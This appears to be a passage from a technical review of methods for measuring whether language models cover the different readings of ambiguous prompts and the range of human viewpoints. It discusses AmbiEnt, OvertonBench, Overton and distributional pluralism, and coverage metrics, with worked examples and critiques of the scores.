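| Model and method | Reported coverage | Share of answers that differ | Estimated different correct diagnoses |
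|---|---|---|---|
| First model, three samples | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.2 |
| First model, one list | 0.67 | 0.99 | 2.0 |
| Second model, three samples | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Second model, one list | 0.49 | 1.00 | 1.5 |

Listing helped the first model slightly and harmed the second according to the reported score, but it helped both according to the estimate. The estimate assumes that repeated answers are correct as often as the others. They are likely correct more often, in which case the sampling figures should be even lower.

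Versions that Puri and colleagues trained to list answers reached coverage of 0.79 and 0.77 with no repeats, or about 2.3 to 2.4 different correct diagnoses. When they lengthened the list from two diagnoses to five in a separate test, reported coverage fell from 0.78 to 0.62, but the average number of correct diagnoses rose from about 1.6 to 3.1.

Listing can still be worse for someone who reads only one answer. In the first model's lists, the first diagnosis was correct 42% of the time, compared with 50% for a randomly chosen sample. For the second model, the figures were 32% and 55%.

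### Tests that need no sampled answers

Liu and colleagues used AmbiEnt to test whether models could write out the meanings of an ambiguous sentence, recognise meanings someone else had written, and predict text that follows from each meaning.

In the writing test, the model is told that the sentence is ambiguous, given four worked examples and asked for two or three meanings. Three crowdworkers reviewed the answers for 50 sentences. A model passed on a sentence if a majority accepted every meaning as plausible and agreed with the label the model gave it. GPT-4 passed on 32% of sentences, whereas AmbiEnt's own rewrites passed a similar check 89.7% of the time.

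Even 32% may overstate how well GPT-4 identified the source of the ambiguity. Models sometimes added a conclusion to the sentence instead of explaining the ambiguity. For "He always ignores his mother's advice to follow his own dreams", ChatGPT added "and therefore does follow his dreams" to one version and the opposite to the other. This separates the meanings but doesn't explain that "to follow his own dreams" could be either the advice or his reason for ignoring it.

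In the recognition test, the model sees the ambiguous sentence with one of its meanings and judges whether four statements are true: the sentence may mean this, does not necessarily mean this, cannot mean this, and can only mean this. The first two are true and the others are false. GPT-4 judged 63.0% of the statements correctly, but it got all four right for only 2.5% of meanings, less than the 6.25% expected from guessing. For 76% of pairs of meanings, it agreed that the sentence may have either meaning, but also that it can only have the first and that it can only have the second.

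The third test is the comparison of continuations. For 100 continuations $c_j$ of a clear rewrite $d_i$, the score is the average drop in log-likelihood after the ambiguous sentence $a$:

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100} \log \frac{P(c_j \mid d_i)}{P(c_j \mid a)}$$

Suppose the model treats the ambiguous sentence as a mixture of its meanings, with weight $w_i$ on meaning $i$, and each continuation fits only one meaning. Then $P(c \mid a) = w_i P(c \mid d_i)$ for a continuation $c$ that fits meaning $i$, and the average log ratio of $P(c \mid d_i)$ to $P(c \mid a)$ is $\log(1/w_i)$. With base-2 logarithms, a weight of 50% gives 1 bit and a weight of 5% gives 4.3 bits. The test can therefore detect a meaning with a weight of 5%, which ten samples would usually miss.

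A model passes if it gives every true meaning a lower score than a decoy sentence with one noun swapped. The table shows results for all three tests.

| Model | Written meanings accepted | True/false accuracy | Continuation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 | 0% | 56.4% | 81.0% |
| LLaMA 65B | 10% | 55.0% | 68.9% |
| GPT-3 | 2% | 57.8% | 75.7% |
| InstructGPT | 4% | 49.6% | 71.4% |
| ChatGPT | 18% | 57.7% | |
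| GPT-4 | 32% | 63.0% | |
| Guessing | | 50% | 32.8% |

FLAN-T5's scores reverse the pattern in NoveltyBench, where models could list answers they rarely sampled. But the continuation test is lenient, because a model could give a true meaning very little weight and still pass, as long as the decoy fits even less well. Differences in style between the sentences can also affect the score.

These results are from 2023, and newer models can probably write out readings much better. For instance, GPT-6 Sol fully covered 54 of 90 AMBROSIA questions in 2026 when it listed the readings before answering. That test used database questions and a different scoring method, so it does not measure how much models have improved on AmbiEnt.

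An evaluator could adapt the continuation test to check whether Qwen3 4B gives any probability to the readings missing from its samples. For the film request, they would compare the probability of the query without brackets after the original prompt and after a prompt that applies the budget only to thrillers. If the probabilities were 2% and 40%, the model would be giving that reading a weight of roughly $0.02/0.40 = 5\%$ under the original prompt. This calculation needs no sampling and avoids truncation, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. The evaluator should average over several queries for each reading, since a change in the prompt may affect how the model writes SQL.

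### Single responses that keep several readings open

Most users see one response, so an evaluator also needs to know whether that response leaves more than one reading open. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) checked this by hand. They wrote 24 prompts about unclear social situations, such as a supervisor who has become cold for no stated reason, and sent them to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025. The uncertainty was mostly about another person's behaviour rather than the wording of the prompt, but the same method would work for ambiguous prompts.

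A response counted as preserving ambiguity if it acknowledged the uncertainty, did not settle on one interpretation, and gave no advice that assumed one. Yuan and colleagues report that only 9 of the 72 responses (12.5%) met these criteria, even though the models had been told in the system prompt that the situation was ambiguous.

Their other figures imply an even lower number. They say that the nine responses showed none of the patterns that settle an ambiguity. One such pattern is advice that assumes an interpretation. Eight Claude responses, one GPT-4o response and no Gemini responses lacked it. Another is cautious language that still favours a single interpretation, and only two of Claude's responses lacked that. At most two Claude responses and one GPT-4o response could therefore have avoided both patterns, or three of the 72 in total. Nine is also the number of responses without advice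 that assumes an interpretation, so the published figure may reflect only that part of the rule.

The coding is also subjective. The first author coded all the responses, and the paper gives no measure of agreement with a second coder. In one case, Gemini advised a direct but gentle conversation with a friend who had not repaid a debt. Yuan and colleagues counted this as settling the ambiguity, but another coder might consider the advice sensible whether the friend had forgotten or was avoiding payment.

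Whether a user tells a story in the first or third person can affect which interpretation a response adopts. Responses developed the narrator's suspicion into a firmer account in 13 of 36 cases with first-person prompts and 7 of 36 with third-person prompts. An evaluator who tests only one version could mistake an effect of the wording for a fixed preference of the model.

A response can leave an ambiguity open without covering every reading. One prompt describes a woman who laughed all evening but left without mentioning another meeting. Suppose the reference set has three explanations: she was interested, polite or shy. The responses below are illustrative.

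| Response | Recall | Preserves ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| "She likes you, so ask her out." | 1/3 | No |
| "She may be interested, polite or shy. You can't tell yet." | 3/3 | Yes |
| "She may be polite or shy, but she is probably interested, so ask her out." | 3/3 | No |
| "Nobody could know from one evening." | 0/3 | Yes |

To separate these cases, an evaluator should have two people independently record which readings each response mentions, whether it favours one, and whether its advice would make sense under the others. Recording these separately would show whether they disagree about the readings or only about the advice. Searching for words such as "may" or "probably" would not separate the cases, because Yuan and colleagues found cautious language that still supported one conclusion in 63 of the 72 responses.

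## Viewpoint coverage measured against people's own answers

An annotator can find the readings of a database question by looking at the tables, but no such check exists for "Is piracy theft?" One person might say yes because piracy costs artists money, and another might say no because the owner still has the original. They disagree partly because they mean different things by "theft", and no annotator has the authority to rule out either meaning. Evaluators can instead ask many people the question and measure how many of their views a model covers.

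Viewpoint coverage counts differences of opinion as well as differences of reading, because two people can understand a question about gun control in the same way and still give opposite answers. An evaluator who wanted to measure only differences of reading would also have to ask each person what they took the question to mean.

### One broad response or a spread of responses

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The set of all reasonable answers is the Overton window, a term from politics for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. An Overton pluralistic model can cover this window across a set of responses or in one response that combines them. A distributionally pluralistic model instead matches how often a population $G$ gives each answer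 $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$P_{\text{model}}(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x)$$

Overton pluralism usually calls for one response that covers several views. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for advice, where people benefit from weighing them. Distributional pluralism calls for a range of responses, each of which may express only one view. It suits simulations, such as testing a survey on a model before sending it to people.

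Suppose 60% of a population holds one view, 30% a second and 10% a third. The table compares three ways a model could respond.

| Behaviour | Views in one response | Matches the population | Chance that a random person finds their own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets out all three views every time | 3 of 3 | No | 100% |
| Gives one view, in the proportions 60:30:10 | 1 of 3 | Yes | 46% |
| Always gives the most common view | 1 of 3 | No | 60% |

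If 60% of people hold one view, 30% a second and 10% a third, a model that gives each view in those proportions will match a randomly chosen person's view 46% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2$). A model that always gives the majority view will match 60% of the time, even though it doesn't reflect the range of views in the population.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that training a base model into an assistant makes its responses more alike but also longer, with each one combining information that the base model would have spread across several. If so, a drop in variety among samples can overstate how many viewpoints the model has lost.

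A model can mention several views and still favor one of them. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 medical cases with two reasonable recommendations each, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. Twenty-five physicians chose one recommendation per case, and 12 language models answered each case ten times at a temperature of 1. The physicians' choices had a median entropy of 0.855 bits, equivalent to a split of 18 to 7. For 11 of the 12 models the median was 0, meaning that in at least half the cases the model gave the same recommendation all ten times. The models' responses often acknowledged values on both sides, so a lenient count of viewpoints would include both, even though nearly every patient with a given case would receive the same advice from a given model.

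It is debatable whether a model's answers should split as the physicians' did. Each physician answered only once, so the study does not show whether an individual doctor would be less consistent than a model. A patient may also not want chance to decide their treatment, and Sorensen and colleagues accept that randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

### How OvertonBench finds viewpoints

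Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, built a test called OvertonBench from the views of 1,208 people in the United States. It has 15 political questions and 45 about everyday life and values, including the one about piracy. Each participant answered three questions, which gives about 60 people per question. For each question, a participant did three things:

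1. They wrote their own view in 75 to 300 characters.
2. They read responses from eight language models and rated each from 1 to 5 for how far it represented their perspective.
3. They voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten statements by other people.

A program identifies the viewpoints by grouping people who voted similarly. It codes agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and neutrality as 0. It starts a new group when someone's votes are far from those of every existing group, and merges groups that are very close. Since nobody votes on every statement, it compares two people only on statements that both voted on. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried many settings for each question and kept the one that separated the groups best.

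This method lets participants set the boundaries between views, whereas embedding distance would leave that to a model. The groups also seem to reflect real differences, since people approved of 85% of the statements by others in their group and 49% of those by people outside it. However, 49% is high enough to suggest that some groups hold variants of one view. The program may divide opinion too finely, just as an annotator can split a word like "best" into too many readings.

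A group counts as covered if its members' average rating of the response is at least 4. With $K$ groups, of which group $k$ has $n_k$ of the $N$ participants and an average rating of $\bar{r}_k$, the two scores for a question are

$$\text{equal} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\{\bar{r}_k \geq 4\}, \qquad \text{weighted} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\, \mathbb{1}\{\bar{r}_k \geq 4\}$$

The OvertonScore is a model's average coverage over all questions. On gun control, for example, the program found six groups. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, which contained about 61% and 5% of participants. It therefore scored $2/6 = 0.33$ when every group counted equally and 0.66 when each group was weighted by its share of participants. The other seven models covered none.

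The cut-off of 4 is stricter than the paper's definition, which says a response covers a view if a majority of the people who hold it feel represented. If three people in a group of five give a rating of 5 and two give a 1, most of them feel represented, but the average is 3.4, which is below the cut-off.

The cut-off can also favour small groups. Suppose every participant is equally likely to rate a response 5 or 2, so that small and large groups are equally satisfied on average. A group of one is covered half the time, but a group of 30 is covered only about 5% of the time, because it needs at least 20 ratings of 5 to reach an average of 4.

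### What the models scored

The table shows scores statistically adjusted for question difficulty. The last two rows are for comparison. One shows a model that covers a single group per question (the largest, for the weighted score), and the other counts a group as covered if any of the eight models covered it.

| Model | Equal weights | Population weights | Equal weights, political | Equal weights, everyday |
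|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |
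| One group per question | 0.169 | 0.524 | | |
| Any of the eight models | 0.687 | 0.768 | | |

With equal weights, only Gemma differs clearly from the average. The ranking also depends on the topic, since DeepSeek V3 comes last on political questions and first on everyday ones. With population weights, seven of the eight models score below 0.524, the score a model would get by satisfying only the largest group every time. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings within large groups are noisier, and the effect of group size on the cut-off is in the same direction.

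With cut-offs from 3.6 to 3.9, the typical rank correlation with the original order of the models was 0.64, so about 5 of the 28 pairs swapped places. The top three stayed the same.

Evaluating a new model would normally require new participants to rate its responses, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict the ratings. For each prediction, they gave it the participant's written view and their ratings of the seven other responses. On the political questions, its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging those seven ratings.

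Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between scores from human ratings and from the judge. That figure overstates how well the judge reproduces the human ranking, because they replaced the ratings of one model at a time and kept the human ratings for the other seven. Ranking all eight models by the judge's scores gives a correlation of only 0.26 with the human ranking, or 0.68 without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge overrated. The judge's scores for three newer models (0.348 for Grok 4, 0.327 for GPT-5.1 and 0.188 for Gemini 3 Pro) are therefore weak evidence about how those models compare with the others.

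### "Does this represent me?" or "Is my view included?"

Participants answered the question "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?", which can itself be read in two ways. Someone might give a high rating if their view appears anywhere in the response, or only if the response as a whole reflects their view.

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) argue that the original judge prompt follows the second reading and so favours responses that take one side. Because they were training models to present many views, they rewrote the prompt so that the judge checks whether the response contains at least one clear perspective that matches the participant's. The table illustrates the difference with made-up ratings from three groups.

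| Response | Ratings, "represents me" | Coverage | Ratings, "includes my view" | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the first group's view | 5, 1, 1 | 1/3 | 5, 1, 1 | 1/3 |
| Sets out all three views evenly | 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 4, 4, 4 | 3/3 |

Under the first wording, a response that exactly fits the definition of Overton pluralism can score zero. Fu and colleagues do not report scores for the same responses under both wordings, so the size of the wording's effect on scores is unknown.

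In OvertonBench, o4-mini represented only the view in favour of regulation on a question about carbon emissions, yet its weighted score was 0.80 because about 80% of participants were in the group that held that view. The model scored highest on the political questions, although an earlier study of the same questions had ranked it the second most politically slanted. Across seven models, those with higher coverage tended to be seen as more slanted (a correlation of −0.41, where lower slant scores mean a stronger lean towards the Democrats), but seven models are too few to show that the relationship is real. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that readers may see a response with several views as biased. Another explanation is that siding with the majority satisfies a large group.

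Fu and colleagues used the new wording with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. When asked to consider several perspectives, GPT-5.4 scored 0.441 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.337. Qwen3 8B scored 0.428 after their training. These scores are not comparable with the human ones because both the judge and the question changed.

Asking about inclusion tests whether readers can find their view in the response. Asking about representation can reveal that a response mentions a view only to dismiss it, or describes it in a way its supporters would reject. A judge model may miss these problems. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) reports that language models overestimate the number of viewpoints in a text and misread concessions, such as "although some people value gun ownership". An evaluator could ask participants whether the response includes their view, whether it describes that view fairly, and whether it favours another.

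Flattering responses can also score well on the question about representation. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks people's free-form answers into separate claims and measures how many a model covers. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed. That user might feel well represented by a response that leaves out other people's views, so evaluators should test prompts both with and without a stated belief.

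### Longer responses

A response can include more views simply by being longer, as with the long passages that scored well in ASQA. Fu and colleagues saw this during training. They gave a model a reward of up to 1.5 for the share of reference viewpoints it matched and up to 0.3 for the share of its own viewpoints that were distinct. Response length settled with both rewards, but when they removed the one for distinct viewpoints, responses kept getting longer after about 20 training steps.

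The extra length did not help. On prompts with five reference viewpoints, the model's entailment score was 53.9 without the reward for distinctness and 54.6 with it. Increasing that reward until both rewards had equal weight lowered the score to 43.7.

Training can matter more than response length. GPT-OSS 20B averaged 897 tokens per response and scored 34.0 across all the prompts, while the trained Qwen2.5 3B scored 46.7 with summaries of 327 tokens. The comparison favors the trained model because the 327 tokens exclude the list of perspectives it writes before each summary, and because its training prompts came from the same dataset as the test. To compare models fairly, an evaluator could give them all the same word limit and count the whole response.

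### Using individual answers as the reference set

Viewpoint groups need votes from participants, which few datasets have. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, skip the grouping and treat each person's answer as an entry in the reference set. One of their tasks is the Alternative Uses Task, a creativity test in which people suggest uses for an everyday object, in this case a rope. The method has four steps:

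1. Split people's answers at random into a reference set and a held-out set of the same size, with 2,000 answers each for the rope task.
2. Convert all the answers, including 2,000 from the model, into embeddings.
3. For each reference answer, find the distance to its 15th-nearest neighbour in the reference set. The median of these distances is the radius $\varepsilon$.
4. Count a reference answer as covered if any of the model's answers lies within $\varepsilon$ of it.

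If $H$ is the reference set, $M$ is the set of model answers and $d$ is the distance from an answer to the nearest member of a set, the two scores are

$$\text{LLM Coverage} = \frac{|\{h \in H : d(h, M) \leq \varepsilon\}|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{In-Boundary Rate} = \frac{|\{m \in M : d(m, H) \leq \varepsilon\}|}{|M|}$$

In their example, four people suggest "lasso cattle", "lasso cows and steer", "create a swing" and "wear it as a belt". A model suggests "lasso cattle", "create a swing" and "use it as a lash". Its first answer is close to both lasso answers and its second matches the swing answer, so coverage is 3/4. Nobody suggested a lash, so the in-boundary rate is 2/3.

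Repeating the calculation with the held-out people in place of the model gives a human-to-human baseline. This is the share of the reference set that a same-sized sample of people would cover, which is a fairer target than 100%. Yang and colleagues averaged results over 50 random splits and tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their other tasks were naming ten unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction.

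| Source of answers | Rope: coverage | Rope: in-boundary | Words: coverage | Words: in-boundary | Fan fiction: coverage | Fan fiction: in-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, temperature 0.3 | 0.208 | 0.971 | 0.220 | 0.985 | 0.399 | 0.973 |
| Models, temperature 1.0 | 0.495 | 0.917 | 0.552 | 0.969 | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Held-out people | 0.889 | 0.900 | 0.894 | 0.930 | 0.885 | 0.899 |

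Raising the temperature more than doubled coverage on the rope task, and coverage rose for all five models. This shows that a higher temperature can change what models suggest as well as how they word it. But even at a temperature of 1, models covered little more than half as much as people did.

The in-boundary rate fell from 0.971 to 0.917, and Yang and colleagues suggest that answers outside the boundary are less useful. However, the held-out people had an even lower rate, 0.900. Some answers outside the boundary are simply unusual, so the in-boundary rate is a poor substitute for checking whether an answer is valid. A model could also get a perfect rate by repeating one common suggestion.

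Coverage depends heavily on the radius. The table shows the models' average coverage of rope answers at different radii, as a share of the human baseline. The radii are percentiles of the distances from step 3, and the main results use the 50th.

| Percentile used for the radius | 25th | 50th | 75th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model coverage as a share of human coverage | 0.205 | 0.396 | 0.595 | 0.758 |

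Model coverage stays below human coverage at every radius and with two other embedding models, so the direction of the result is much more reliable than its size. Coverage also depends on sample size. With 200 answers instead of 2,000, the best model's coverage on the rope task falls from 0.622 to 0.327, and human coverage falls from 0.889 to 0.631.

To check the matches, two people and two language models compared sampled answers with the nearest model answer to each. On the rope task, they judged 77% of covered answers clearly similar to that model answer, versus 23% of uncovered ones. For fan fiction, they found clearly similar events in only 32% of covered passages. Coverage is therefore a reasonable measure for short suggestions but a loose one for stories.

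Yang and colleagues also compared coverage with the mean cosine distance among a model's own answers. Across ten combinations of model and temperature, the rank correlation was 0.69 for rope uses and 0.35 for fan fiction. Models with more varied answers tend to cover more human answers, but not reliably.

None of the five models is close to the current frontier, so newer models might do better. The rope task also has many answers but only one reading. To apply the method to an ambiguous prompt, an evaluator could ask people to answer the prompt and say what they took it to mean, then embed only their interpretations.

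### Equal weights or population weights

Weighting all views equally follows the definition of Overton pluralism, which considers only whether a view is in the Overton window. This suits readers who want to learn what they have overlooked, since the views they haven't heard are often rare ones. But it also makes the score depend on how finely the evaluator divides opinion into separate views.

OvertonBench's question on gay conversion shows how much weighting groups equally can affect scores. The program divided about 61 participants into 13 groups. Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered two groups containing 82% of participants, and o4-mini covered five containing 87%. These published figures imply that at least 11 of the 13 groups had only one member. Because every group counts equally, o4-mini's score of 0.38 is two and a half times Claude's 0.15, although the groups o4-mini covered had only about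 three more people in total.

Weighting groups by population removes this problem, but a model can then score well without representing any minority view. On the carbon emissions question, o4-mini could score 0.80 while leaving out three of the four groups.

Yang and colleagues' coverage metric gives each person's answer equal weight, so popular ideas count for more. If 500 of 2,000 people suggest making a swing, a model can cover a quarter of the reference set with that one answer. The models missed rare answers more often than people did. On the rope task, the best model reached 70% of human coverage overall, but only 41% of human coverage on the 30% of answers most unlike the rest.

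A compromise is to set a minimum level of support and weight every view that meets it equally. Sorensen and colleagues suggest such a threshold as one way to define the Overton window. With about 60 participants, a 5% threshold would require at least three people to hold a view. That would exclude one-person groups, but also some views that are rare in the sample and important to the people who hold them. Reporting the weighted score as well, and listing the excluded views, would let readers judge the threshold's effect.

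### Who decides which views are legitimate

People who hold a view are better placed than outsiders to define it and judge whether a response represents it, because outsiders may merge views that participants consider different, or accept a caricature. But participants' votes measure agreement, not whether a view is true or safe to repeat.

Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if it has either evidence or popular support, so a minority view with some evidence can qualify, and so can a popular belief with very little. An evaluator who counts too many answers as reasonable will reward false balance, in which a response presents weak and strong positions as equals. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a response could state how much support or certainty each view has. Someone reading about a medical dispute would then learn that a minority position exists without mistaking it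 for the consensus.

Experts could remove unsupported factual claims, though Sorensen and colleagues warn that expert review is hard to scale. Experts also have no special authority on questions of value, such as how a family should divide the care of an elderly parent. For a question that mixes fact and value, experts could check the factual claims and a wider group could decide which priorities belong on the list.

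The choice of which views count is less visible when a language model writes the list. Fu and colleagues call their training references "human reference perspectives", but a language model wrote the originals and people reviewed them. Like expert-made lists, these may leave out some views.

The choice of population also matters. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size. In one, 80% prefer option A, and in the other, 20% do. A model that reverses these figures matches the overall population exactly, because half prefer each option, but it is wrong by 60 percentage points about both groups. An average coverage score can likewise hide that a model serves one group well and another badly.

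In their survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani found four that measured Overton pluralism against an eligible human population, and none of the four compared countries or social groups. OvertonBench's participants all lived in the United States, so its groups may lack views on working hours or religion that are common elsewhere. An evaluator who plans to use a model in several countries would need to collect views in each one and report each country's scores separately.
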